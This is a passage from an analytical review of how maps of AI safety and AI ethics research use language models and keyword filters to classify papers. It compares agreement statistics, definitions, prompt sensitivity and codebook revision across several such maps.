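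Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, then read the 11,831 papers that matched, in batches of eight, with each batch from a single conference. For the second test, two annotators made their own decisions on 120 of these papers, 40 each from ACL 2025 (a language-processing conference), NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2022.

Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of .925 between the annotators, and agreement of .91 and .94 between each annotator and the model. They also report that these pairs agreed on 111, 109 and 113 examples, respectively. Dividing these counts by 120 gives the three reported values, so the "kappa" appears to be raw agreement.

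The mix-up makes little difference here. Based on the share of papers it kept from each of these sources, the model would have accepted about 59% of the sample. With labels split this evenly, chance agreement is about 0.52, so raw agreement of 0.925 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.84.

The pairwise agreement counts of 111, 109 and 113 out of 120 papers are also impossible if all three annotators answered yes or no for every paper. For each paper, either all three agree, which makes three agreeing pairs, or exactly two do, which makes one. Both numbers are odd, so the total for 120 papers must be even, but the counts add up to 333. Either one of the counts is wrong, or the annotators were choosing among more than two labels, perhaps safety, ethics and neither.

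A small counting error would not change the main finding that the model agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern for political texts. With only 120 decisions, the true agreement rate could be about five percentage points higher or lower.

The larger gap is that all 120 papers had passed the keyword filter. The filter removed 90,498 others, and Roytburg and Miller report no sample from these. If 1% of them were about safety or ethics, the map would be missing about 900 papers, compared with the 6,442 it contains. The dataset also lacked abstracts for about 800 NeurIPS papers, so the keywords could only have matched their titles.

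Another reason to look more closely is that the keyword filter matched 13% of papers at NeurIPS but only about 6% at ICLR and ICML, even though the three conferences publish similar research.

| Conference | All papers | After keywords | After the model | Share of matching papers that the model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |

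Roytburg and Miller do not explain why the model rejected almost half of the papers that matched the keywords at NeurIPS and almost none at ICLR. The two filters may have compensated for each other, since the final shares are close, at 5% to 7% of each conference's papers. But the keywords determined nearly the whole selection at ICLR, and none of the 120 checked decisions involved ICLR papers.

The second test also provides little evidence about the most important label in their study, whether a paper belongs to safety or to ethics. The model assigned each paper a category, but Roytburg and Miller based the published split on keywords. They labeled a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety phrases, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics phrases, and "mixed" otherwise. The safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so any paper that contains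 "AI transparency" matches both lists. The closest thing to a test of this split is the original keyword test, in which the safety phrases also matched many papers that were not about safety.

### A second model as the checker

Silva used no keyword filter, so a model screened all 69,290 papers with a usable abstract. To test the labels, Silva gave the same prompts to Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model. The map was made with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so its labels are less likely to share quirks with Gemma's than with those of another DeepSeek model.

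The screening sample had 400 papers, 100 from each of the four classes. The models disagreed about whether to keep 30 of them. Papers that the map's model had kept made up half of the sample but only 12% of the full collection, so Silva weighted the results to match the collection. Weighted agreement was 98%, with a kappa of 0.89, so the rarity of safety and ethics papers does not explain the high agreement. With Gemma's labels, 12.5% of the collection would have passed screening, close to the 12.1% that passed with the map's model.

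The models agreed much less on how central safety or ethics was to a paper. Kappa was 0.46, and given the sample size, the true value could plausibly be between 0.30 and 0.61.

This second sample of 454 papers consisted of all 254 papers in the collection that focus on race, which is the subject of Silva's study, along with 100 ethics papers and 100 randomly drawn safety papers. It was not designed mainly to test a map of safety research. Gemma also received the class assigned in the first stage, so the test could not show whether it would have classified a safety paper as an ethics paper. Similarly, if the second stage's longer prompt led the map's own model to prefer a different class, the program recorded the disagreement but kept the original class.

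Agreement on topics was high, with a kappa of 0.83, but the models only had to agree on a broad group of topics. One group contains deception, control, biorisk and tests for dangerous capabilities, so the figure doesn't show whether a model can tell these apart, which matters to readers looking for neglected topics.

One of the paper's two authors then used titles and abstracts to settle all 131 disagreements on the labels that the findings rely on. The author agreed with the map's labels in 96 cases (73%). More than half of the disagreements were about race or social harm and don't affect which papers count as safety research.

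| Label in dispute | Disagreements | Author sided with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop at screening | 30 | 12 |
| Central enough to stay in the map | 34 | 29 |
| Race and social harm | 67 | 55 |

The human review partly reverses the impression the kappas give. Screening had the higher kappa, but when the models disagreed, Gemma was right more often than the model that made the map. On centrality, where kappa was low, the author nearly always preferred the map's label. A low kappa between two models doesn't prove that the first model's labels are poor, because the second model may be worse at the task.

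Silva overruled the model's screening decision in 18 cases, and in all of them the model had kept a paper that Silva would have dropped. These 18 papers are 9% of the 200 kept papers in the sample. Silva intended the screening to lean toward keeping papers, but does not report how many of the 18 the second stage removed.

Neither the 73% nor the 98% is an accuracy rate because, as Silva acknowledges, the review missed any error that both models made. On centrality, the models agreed on 420 of the 454 papers. Silva read only the other 34 and found five errors by the map's model. If Silva had also read the 420 and rejected 5% of their labels, that would have added 21 errors, about four times as many as the review found.

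The same problem affects the search for missing papers. The screening sample included 200 papers that the map's model had dropped. The author saw only those that Gemma classified as relevant, and found none that should have stayed. Reading all 200 would have been more informative, though still not conclusive. If 1% of the 60,916 dropped papers belonged in the study, the map would be missing about 600 safety or ethics papers, but about 13% of samples of this size would contain none of them.

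Only one person made the decisions, so Silva could not measure how often a second person would have agreed. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the author could see the models' labels, which might have influenced the decisions.

Finally, Silva compared the two maps' labels for the 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. The labels agree closely on ethics and much less on safety, mainly because the maps define safety differently. The agreement on ethics is encouraging, since the two teams used different models and prompts. The comparison can't show whether either map's safety labels fit its own definition.

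### Maps without a published test

For the AI Safety Research Tracker, DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted papers into four classes that closely resemble Silva's and scored how central safety was to each safety paper on a seven-point rubric. The tracker's makers don't describe comparing its output with human labels or a second model's. They say they revised the prompt to make the classification fair by their own criteria, which implies that they read some of the output, but they don't say how many papers they read or how often the model was wrong.

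They considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk but decided against it, because they found that models did this poorly and noticed that people sometimes disagreed with each other too.

Silva's tests are the closest available evidence on the Tracker's labels, since both use similar classes, overlapping conferences and models from the same family. If Silva's results applied to the Tracker, its screening would be fairly consistent and its centrality scores less so. But the prompts differ, so the results don't establish how reliable the Tracker's labels are.

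The Tracker's makers offer no test of its labels, but they have published the labels, the prompts, the code and the model's reasoning for each paper, and they ask readers to report mistakes. Anyone could therefore check the labels in a few days. Silva plans to release the same kind of material once a venue accepts the paper.

Readers' corrections are useful, but they are likely to remove a map's false positives faster than its false negatives. The Tracker's website lets visitors search its 2,328 safety papers, and a specialist who browses them may well notice one that doesn't belong. To notice a missing paper, a reader has to know it exists and look for it. Authors may look for their own papers, but few people will look for anyone else's.

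*The Guardrail*, a website that collects new arXiv papers every day, also leaves the sorting to a model. Gemini 3 Flash judges whether the papers are relevant to AI safety and sorts them into ten areas and 52 narrower tags. The site's maker has asked readers how to improve it.

The database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* depends on Claude at nearly every step, and the author reports no human check of Claude's decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 read about 30% of the papers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 70%, because the author switched to the cheaper model once the number of papers became clear. Without a set of papers that both models read, readers can't tell whether two entries differ because of the papers or because of the change of model. The author also had Claude score each paper for novelty, applicability and computing needs, but advises readers not to put much weight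 on the scores.

Labels without a published test may still be good, since current models often match human coders well. But Asirvatham and colleagues found near-random results on some tasks, which is a good reason to test each map's own codebook.

### When people do most of the labelling

ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes how analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used a draft definition to label research articles as safety or not. They revised the definition over several rounds of labelling, which gave them a chance to find unclear wording, and then built a classifier from their labels to apply the definition to a very large collection. Because the classifier learns from articles that people have already labelled, someone may have to label examples of a new line of safety work before the classifier recognises it.

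People can read everything if the map is small enough. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) covered 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They judged relevance from the title and abstract, consulted the full paper when unsure, and gave each paper the category that fitted best. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the categories and changed some as a result.

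In this case the model checked the people's work, and a person went back to the paper whenever they disagreed. This is a good way to catch careless mistakes but a weaker way to measure accuracy, because people who have seen the model's answer are no longer independent of it. The description of the method gives no figures for how often the model and the authors disagreed, or how often two authors disagreed with each other.

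The most serious known error in this map was the omission of some relevant papers, caused by a fault in the code that collected papers from arXiv. Delaney and colleagues issued a corrected version on 25 September 2024. Comparing categories could not have revealed the fault, because annotators never saw the missing papers.

A search can miss papers even when its code works. Delaney and colleagues searched arXiv titles for certain terms and looked for papers linked from the companies' websites. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work estimated that the automatically sorted list lacked about half of it. Neither search had found most of the papers this reader pointed out. A few omissions can noticeably change a map of 80, because three of its nine non-empty categories contain only one or two papers.

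The 2025 "shallow review" of technical AI safety, a yearly catalogue of research agendas and their papers, is larger and relies more on models. According to its *Methodology* page, the team collected about 3,300 candidate links from arXiv, forums, researchers' reading lists and other places. A language model first filtered the links for relevance and assigned them to agendas. The team found that this led to "systematic omissions", so it went through the links and reclassified them by hand. The review includes 700 to 800 of the links.

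The manual pass was thorough, but it covered only the links that a cautious version of the model's filter had let through. A paper the filter wrongly removed could be recovered only if someone found it another way. The team made this more likely by adding many links by hand, having ten friends in the field review the draft of about 80 pages, and asking 50 researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. Asking specialists what is missing is one of the few checks that can find papers every earlier step overlooked, but it finds only papers they know and remember.

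The team doesn't say how many papers the model omitted or what kind, so other mapmakers can't use its experience to estimate what their own maps are missing. The team also tried having a model revise the list of agendas to fit the papers, but found the results poor. It warns readers not to treat a missing paper or researcher as strong evidence that the work is irrelevant.

In the table below, "none reported" means that the makers' published account of the map mentions no such check.

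| Map and step | Source of comparison labels | Sample | Result | What the check left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toney-Wails and colleagues, AI or not AI | arXiv's subject categories | 2,500 papers for GPT-4 | 94% raw agreement | AI safety as a separate field |
| Roytburg and Miller, keywords | Safety and ethics surveys, plus random NeurIPS papers | 225 papers | Found 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers | Papers with vocabulary unlike that of the surveys |
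| Roytburg and Miller, model filter | Two annotators | 120 decisions | 91% and 94% raw agreement | 90,498 papers without a keyword |
| Silva, screening | A second model | 400 papers | Kappa 0.89 | Errors common to both models |
| Silva, centrality | A second model | 454 papers, about 100 of them on safety | Kappa 0.46 | Errors common to both models |
| Silva, disagreements | One author | 131 labels | Author sided with the map on 96 | Papers on which the models agreed |
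| AI Safety Research Tracker | None reported | None | None | All labels |
| Claude-read database, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | None reported | None | None | All labels |
| Delaney and colleagues, categories | The authors and GPT-4o | All 80 papers | Some changes, no agreement figure | Papers outside the two searches |
| 2025 shallow review, *Methodology* | The team, with outside reviewers | All links that passed a cautious filter | Omissions by the model, no count | Links that the filter removed |

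## Which papers do the models misplace, and why?

Two maps of the same conferences can differ on most of the papers labeled as safety research in one of them. The table shows how Silva's screening model classified the 4,317 papers that also appear in Roytburg and Miller's map, matched by title, conference and year. Silva lists explainability separately, while Roytburg and Miller count it as part of safety.

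| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Silva: ethics | Silva: safety | Silva: reliability and explainability | Silva: general machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The maps agree on 81% of the ethics papers but only 27% of the safety papers, about 514 of 1,882. The overlap between the finished maps is probably even smaller, because Silva's second stage removed almost a third of the safety candidates.

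Some of the agreement on ethics comes from easy cases. Roytburg and Miller kept 1,349 papers from FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, and Silva reports agreement above 95% at each. At NeurIPS, where most papers are about neither ethics nor safety, agreement was 37%.

### Different definitions or mistakes?

In Roytburg and Miller's prompt, safety means the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved. Silva limits safety to work on highly capable systems and has a separate class for the reliability of narrower models, such as those that only recognise images. Because the definitions differ, both maps could be right about the 583 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers (31%) that Silva's model put in that class. Counting that class as safety, as Silva suggests for readers who prefer a broader definition, raises agreement from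 27% to 58%.

Differing definitions probably also explain most of the 181 papers that Silva's model classed as ethics. One example of a safety paper in Roytburg and Miller's prompt is a method that makes language models less likely to produce harmful content. Silva treats social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper studies it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. A paper on reducing racist output could therefore reasonably count as either safety or ethics.

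The remaining 604 papers (32%), which Silva's model classed as general machine learning, are harder to explain. According to Silva, they use the vocabulary of safety in another sense, as in conservative reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards, and a conservative method keeps the system close to actions that its training data supports. Researchers often do this to improve performance, even when no one could come to harm. If Silva is right, Roytburg and Miller's model mistook technical terms for safety concerns. Silva's model was instructed to choose safety or ethics when unsure and still classed these papers as general machine learning, which supports Silva's explanation.

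Roytburg and Miller could reply that such work is safety research under their definition. They trace the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that lists five problems. Conservative methods are relevant to two of them, how a system can explore safely and how it can cope with conditions unlike those it trained on. The prompt also lists "scalability" among the topics of safety research. This probably refers to supervising systems as they become more capable, but a model could easily take it to include ordinary work on large-scale training, and the resulting error would be the codebook's fault.

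Neither paper reports a human review of the disputed papers. Roytburg and Miller ran their model on the examples they had collected by hand to test the keywords, and it got all but one right. But those examples came largely from surveys and were mostly clear cases. Misread technical terms could therefore have made anywhere from almost none to about a third of their model's safety labels wrong.

### Safety papers that the comparison leaves out

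The comparison includes only papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, so it can't directly show which ones they missed. The totals suggest that they missed many, since Silva's screening model marked 3,172 papers as safety and only about 680 of them appear in the table.

Some of the other 2,500 come from the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, which Roytburg and Miller did not include. Silva collected 8,616 papers from those meetings. The screening model would have had to mark 29% of them as safety papers to account for the whole gap, but it marked only about 8% of all 2025 papers. Failed title matches and other late-2025 papers explain some of the rest. That probably still leaves around a thousand papers that passed Silva's screening under a narrower definition but are missing from the broader map. Not all of them are about safety, because Silva's screening was lenient.

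The keyword filter is a likely cause. Silva lists the words that safety abstracts use most often to describe harm: "harmful", "attacks", "safety", "alignment", "opaque", "outputs", "adversarial" and "jailbreak". Roytburg and Miller's keyword list includes none of these words by themselves, but has longer forms such as "AI safety", "AI alignment research", "adversarial testing" and "jailbreaking". An abstract about defending a chat model against jailbreak attacks might match no keyword. Their list also includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in abstracts on almost any subject. The filter can therefore exclude central safety papers and still let in a lot of unrelated work. Among papers from the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing research, the model rejected 65% of those that matched a keyword.

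### The Emerging Technology Observatory's boundary

ETO has a broader definition than either of these maps, but it leaves out some of what they count. The table applies each map's written rules to six kinds of paper.

| Kind of paper | Roytburg and Miller | Silva | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of an image classifier | Safety | Reliability | Safety |
| Jailbreak attacks on a chat model | Safety | Safety | Safety |
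| Social bias in a language model | Ethics | Usually ethics | Safety |
| Training methods that protect private data | Ethics | Ethics | Usually outside |
| Public policy on AI | Ethics | Safety or ethics | Usually outside |
| Faster or more accurate training in general | Outside | Outside | Outside |

ETO counts an article as AI safety research only if its main subject is the safe operation of AI systems in use, so a short impact assessment in an unrelated article is not enough. The connection to safety also has to be direct. A method for making AI systems follow utilitarian values would probably count, but an argument that utilitarianism is the best moral theory would not. ETO also excludes research agendas, studies of the safety field itself, and articles about how widespread AI might destabilise some kinds of government. Articles whose main contribution is to reframe a problem are less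 likely to count.

Silva's narrower map includes topics on agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason), policy, and strategy. ETO's rules would probably exclude many of the 64 papers in those topics, so we can't convert one map into the other just by adding or removing a class.

Silva's rules also classify similar work differently depending on the system studied. Research on resisting adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, counts as reliability if the target is a narrow vision model and as safety if the target is a language model. A research group's work can therefore start counting as safety when the group moves from image classifiers to chatbots, even if its research question stays the same.

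ETO's classifier works differently from the language models behind the other two maps. ETO's *Documentation* for its article database describes the steps:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.
2. ETO wrote 83 small rules, called labelling functions, that each suggest a label for some of the articles. Sixty-nine look for words or patterns in the text, or check the venue or the publication year. The other 14 check whether an article belongs to a group of similar texts.
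3. The rules together produced rough labels for the articles, including 15,000 that the staff had not labelled.
4. ETO trained a statistical classifier on the rough labels and tested it against staff labels.

The classifier had a precision of 73.1%, a recall of 79.8%, and an average F1 over both classes of 82.5%. These scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety and that the classifier mislabeled about 13% of the rest as safety articles.

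The model can't make that many false positives across all AI research, because only about 2% of AI articles get the safety label. ETO chose many of the hand-labelled articles because they might be relevant, and most AI articles are easier to reject. The precision of the full map could be higher or lower than 73%, and the test doesn't show which.

The same scores imply that the classifier is about 85% accurate on the test articles, ten percentage points above the agreement between people. This doesn't show that it classifies articles better than a second person would, since the figures come from different samples and ETO developed the rules to reproduce its own staff's labels. Some of the rules also use the publication year, and if they make a recent article more likely to count as safety, the map will show some growth that isn't real.

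Researchers mapping a field can classify papers by source instead of judging each paper's subject. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counted all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES as ethics. For safety, it started with an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers and added work from 35 labs and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers.

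Anyone can apply the ethics rule and get the same result, but it also misplaces papers. In Silva's map, two thirds of ethics papers appeared at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, where this rule would miss them, and 63 safety papers appeared at ethics conferences. The list of labs and researchers has a similar weakness, because an unlisted researcher who has published only a preprint is likely to be left out.

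### Words with two meanings

Even a language model that reads the whole abstract can mistake one sense of a word for another. Silva's model kept 18 papers that Silva would have dropped, and some of these were about bias in the statistical sense, a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. An abstract about reducing this kind of bias may have nothing to do with unfair treatment.

Other wrongly included papers were about the security of narrow models or about game theory. The game-theory papers use "fairness" in its everyday sense, but only as a motivating example. A model that reacts to the subjects an abstract mentions will include such papers, while a careful reader would check what the research contributes.

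Some double meanings are easy to resolve. "Model organism", one of Roytburg and Miller's keywords, means a species such as the fruit fly in biology, but in AI safety it means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A keyword filter can't distinguish the two senses, but a language model that reads the abstract should do so easily. Words that machine-learning researchers themselves use in two senses are harder. A "robust" method may withstand an attacker or just cope with noisy data, and a "control" method may restrain an untrustworthy model or steer a robot arm. These confusions mostly lead models to include papers wrongly, because the familiar word makes the paper look relevant.

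### What happens to doubtful papers

Silva's instruction to keep doubtful papers should lead to wrong inclusions like these 18. ETO's definition has the opposite rule and excludes any article whose subject or relevance to AI is unclear. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, Claude read only the papers that it confidently classed as safety, which should lead to more omissions, though the author doesn't say how many. The maker of *The Guardrail* acknowledges both kinds of error, also without giving figures.

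Two models could therefore read every abstract the same way and apply the same definition but still produce different totals, because one map keeps doubtful papers and the other drops them. Mapmakers should report their rule for doubtful papers along with the definition.

Silva's second stage removed 31% of the safety candidates but only 19% of the ethics candidates. The screening may have let in more doubtful safety papers, or papers about something else may mention safety in passing more often than they do ethics.

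But the second stage checked only how central the concern was and did not move papers between classes. For example, a paper devoted to protecting an image classifier from tampering may well pass this stage if the screening wrongly classes it as safety, because security is its main goal. Checking centrality works better for removing papers that mention safety in passing than for removing papers wholly about a neighbouring subject.

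### Details that an abstract only implies

When a map records details, the typical error is an omission. One of Silva's labels recorded whether an abstract named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva's two models disagreed on 12 papers, and Silva judged the map's label wrong on four of them, each time because the model had missed a reference. It tended to miss abstracts that implied the community without naming it, such as by mentioning "dark-skinned patients". The map's total of 77 such papers is therefore a lower bound. Silva found only four errors, but here too the review could not catch references that both models missed.

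Safety abstracts can be just as indirect. The invented paper on deliberate underperformance never uses the words "deception" or "sandbagging", so a model has to infer the topic from the experiment. A model that looks only for an explicit mention will find none, and the count for that topic will omit the paper.

Other details appear only in the body of a paper. Silva worked from titles and abstracts and plans to recode some papers from their full text. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, to score the full text of 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how far they engage with the other field. On their four-point scale, a paper scores 2 if it only names or cites the other field in passing, perhaps in a review of related work. Abstracts would rarely contain such a mention, so a model that saw only abstracts would probably give many of these papers a 1.

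ETO applies some of its classifiers to any article with an English title or abstract, so when the abstract is missing, they classify the article from little more than its title. Across all subjects, 51% of the articles in ETO's database lack an abstract, though the share may be lower among AI articles.

### One topic per paper

Many safety papers fit more than one topic. If the map allows only one topic per paper, a model and a person can choose different ones even when both understand the paper.

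In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort descriptions of AI risks into seven classes. When they tested it on the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of risks that people had already sorted, it chose the same class 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved risks that could belong to two classes. One description said that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The model classed it as misinformation and the repository had it under discrimination, but both labels are reasonable, and so is privacy.

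Another mismatch is harder to excuse. The description concerned an ideal system that someone uses for a purpose its creators did not intend. The model classed this as malicious use, while the repository listed it under failures and limitations of AI systems. Rao and colleagues defend the model's choice, but an unintended use need not be malicious.

Their other checks show that the measured error rate depends on the method of review. The model's labels matched manual ones for 84% of a sample of 50 risks from their own data. When they later reviewed the classification of every risk in the finished catalogue, they found fewer than 1% misclassified. Perhaps nearly all the mismatches were defensible alternatives. But reviewers may also accept a plausible label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Coders can avoid this problem by listing every category that fits before they see the model's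 answer.

The single-topic rule matters most for small topics. Silva reports that control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, and concludes that catastrophic risks are almost absent from published safety research. The published counts use only each paper's primary topic, although Silva's model could also record a secondary one. A paper like the invented one on deliberate underperformance would not be among the 28 if the model gave interpretability as its primary topic. These topics may well be rare, but the count may leave out papers that address them without being mainly about them.

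Allowing several topics per paper also causes a problem, because the topic counts no longer add up to the number of papers and can't serve as shares of a whole. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh let their human coder give each paper up to three categories of risks and responses to them. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac describes a similar rule for academic subjects such as biology, though not for AI and its subfields. Most articles count towards their three highest-scoring subjects, and ETO warns that this makes the totals higher than readers might expect. For each topic, a map could show both how many papers have it as their primary topic and how many address it at all.

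Finer categories also make it harder to choose the right one. In *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining*, Shahi and Hummel (2026) had language models classify 24,911 papers from their titles and abstracts. Shahi and Hummel excluded papers without an abstract because a title alone often gives too little information. The models chose one of four broad domains, then a subject within it, then a topic within that subject.

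| Level | Number of categories | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4 | 90.1% |
| Subject | 14 | 80.5% |
| Topic | 40 | About 50% |

Part of the decline comes from the step-by-step method, because if the model picks the wrong subject, the right topic is no longer on the list. If these figures describe the whole chain, topic accuracy could not have exceeded about 80%, and the model chose correctly in about 62% of the cases where the right topic was still on the list. Some category names, such as "Thermal Engineering/Process Engineering", made the task harder because they cover several subjects.

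The models date from 2024, and the largest has 70 billion parameters, so current models would probably score higher, but the chain itself would still be a problem. TRecursive, which repeatedly divides AI safety papers into smaller topics, has the same structure, so a paper that goes into the wrong branch early on can't reach the right topic.

### Relevance to existential risk

Some labels require more than describing the paper. One example is a score for relevance to existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The AI Safety Research Tracker deliberately omits this score.

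Abstracts often give a model little information for placing a paper. In Silva's map, 37% of safety papers don't describe any harm, so the model has to infer how the research might prevent a catastrophe. An interpretability paper may report only that the model it studied stores two kinds of information in different places. Whether this matters for human survival depends on what later researchers can do with it.

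Readers also disagree about which research could help. A commenter on the Claude-read database wanted Claude to be told that aligning present systems is different from aligning an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence. Two readers could understand a paper on present systems perfectly and still disagree about its relevance, because only one of them expects its methods to work on much stronger systems. The database's author believes that most of its papers are not substantive, but a topic label can't record that judgement.

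When a model gives each paper a relevance score, the score depends on a position in this dispute that is usually left unstated. Narrower questions avoid this problem, such as whether an abstract names loss of human control as the danger or whether the experiment used a current language model. A second reader can check the answers against the text, and readers can then decide for themselves what those answers mean for existential risk.

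## How much do the labels depend on the prompt and the model?

Two people who use language models to label the same papers with the same definition can still get different labels if they choose different configurations, meaning the model, prompt and settings. Labels can differ between configurations for several reasons, not all of which indicate a problem.

| What changes | What stays the same | Should the labels change? |
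|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the mapmaker just runs the program again | Model, rules and wording | No |
| The wording of the prompt | Model and rules | No |
| A rule in the codebook | Model | Yes, for papers that the rule concerns |
| The model | Rules and wording | No, if both models follow the codebook |

### Running the same prompt again

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. Suppose the model gives "safety" a probability of 52% and "other" 48% for a particular abstract. At a high temperature, repeated runs will produce both labels. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so the label looks certain even though the two probabilities are nearly equal.

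In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, using several wordings of the instructions and repeated runs. Variation between repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the average safety rating. Individual ratings changed from run to run, but the changes mostly cancelled out.

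A count of 2,000 safety papers should therefore change little between runs, but the count for a topic with 28 papers is less reliable. Even at temperature zero, results can differ between runs because the computers that run a model can introduce small differences. Messing cites an experiment in which accuracy at that setting had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points across runs.

### Rewording the same rules

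Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, proposes a measure called inter-prompt reliability. It treats differently worded prompts as if they were different coders. For two prompts *i* and *j* and a set of N texts,

agreement(*i*, *j*) = number of texts that get the same label from both prompts / N

For every pair of prompts, Liu calculates the percentage of items that get the same label from both, then reports the mean and standard deviation across pairs. Suppose a model labels the same 100 abstracts with three wordings of a screening prompt, and the labels match on 95, 93 and 90 abstracts for the three pairs of wordings. The mean is 92.7% and the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points. A low mean shows that labels depend on the wording, and a high standard deviation shows that some pairs of prompts agree much less than others.

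Liu wrote ten formal and ten conversational prompts for each of two tasks and ran them on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from 2024. In the first task, the models sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer each calls for, such as a number, a person or a location. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 39% to 76%. On average, GPT-4o mini gave about 71% of the questions the same label under any pair of prompts.

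In the second task, the models graded the truthfulness of 1,200 statements on a six-level scale. The wording of the prompt hardly affected the scores, and GPT-4o mini's ranged only from 75.5% to 77%. Liu concludes that labels are more stable when a model can rely on factual knowledge. But the score gives partial credit for a grade close to the right one, so it can stay stable even when many individual grades change. Pairs of prompts produced identical grades for only 46% to 71% of the statements.

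The problem is probably smaller for a careful field map than these results suggest. The best and worst prompts for the first task list the six category names without defining them, which leaves the boundary between "entity" and "description" unclear. A full codebook would make such boundaries clearer. Larger models also seem less sensitive to the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell steadily with size within each family of models, though it used exam questions instead of annotation tasks.

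Liu, however, measures raw agreement, which is inflated when a topic is rare. Anyone who uses this method to map AI safety research should also calculate kappa, or simply count how many papers are labeled as safety research under all the prompts.

Liu proposes running several prompts and taking the most common label for each text. With ten prompts per vote, agreement between votes on the first task reached about 95%, and accuracy rose by roughly 9% compared with single prompts. Some of the agreement may come from overlap, because two groups of ten drawn at random from the same 20 prompts share five on average. Voting also multiplies the number of model calls and can't correct an error that most of the prompts produce.

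### Changing a rule

A study can overstate the effect of wording if it treats a prompt with different rules as a rewording. Messing ran four versions of a prompt on a multiple-choice exam, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers ran too long and got cut off. Messing excluded this version because it changed the task. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of uncertainty due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

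The same distinction applies to field maps. In the test by Toney-Wails and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did much better when told to answer "AI" only when confident. That instruction and Silva's instruction to keep a paper when unsure are both rules about doubtful papers. Changing such a rule should change the number of papers counted, so a mapmaker who does this needs to relabel all the years with the new rule.

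Some changed rules are corrections. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) describe a way to find out whether a codebook needs one. They run a model with the original codebook, look for the categories with the most errors, and read five to ten texts for each kind of error. Each error then gets one of four explanations:

- The rule is clear and the model broke it.
- The human label is wrong or inconsistent with others.
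- The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would fix it.
- The definition doesn't settle the case, so someone has to make a new decision about the concept.

Tai and Li revise the codebook only for the third kind, and only if the same problem recurs in most of the texts they read. They then test the revision on new texts, keeping the model and all settings the same. They tried this on two codebooks, one for political violence in Pakistan and one for how politicians claim credit after European summits, and the revisions reduced the targeted errors in both. When they repeated the work with a second model, some revisions helped again, but the effect of others depended on the model. A codebook revised using one model may therefore need to be tested again when a newer model replaces it.

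The European codebook's original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but other coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many cases in discussion without writing down the answers, and a model given only the published text would lack those answers too.

Even a clear new definition may have little effect on a small model. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) swapped the definitions in three political codebooks, so that each category name came with a different category's definition. Mistral 7B followed the new definitions for only 3% to 13% of texts. It kept to the names' original meanings for 21% to 56%, and most of its other answers fitted neither. Further training on human-labelled examples made two small models keep to the original meanings more often, by 5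 to 29 percentage points, and didn't reliably make them follow the new definitions. The training also improved their ordinary accuracy, so better accuracy doesn't show that a model will follow a new definition.

Swapping names is a harsher test than moving a boundary, and current large models would probably do better. Still, anyone mapping the field who narrows the meaning of "alignment" should check that papers near the new boundary change label. They should also update the examples in the prompt, because Mishra and colleagues found that relabelling the examples changed the models' answers even when the texts stayed the same.

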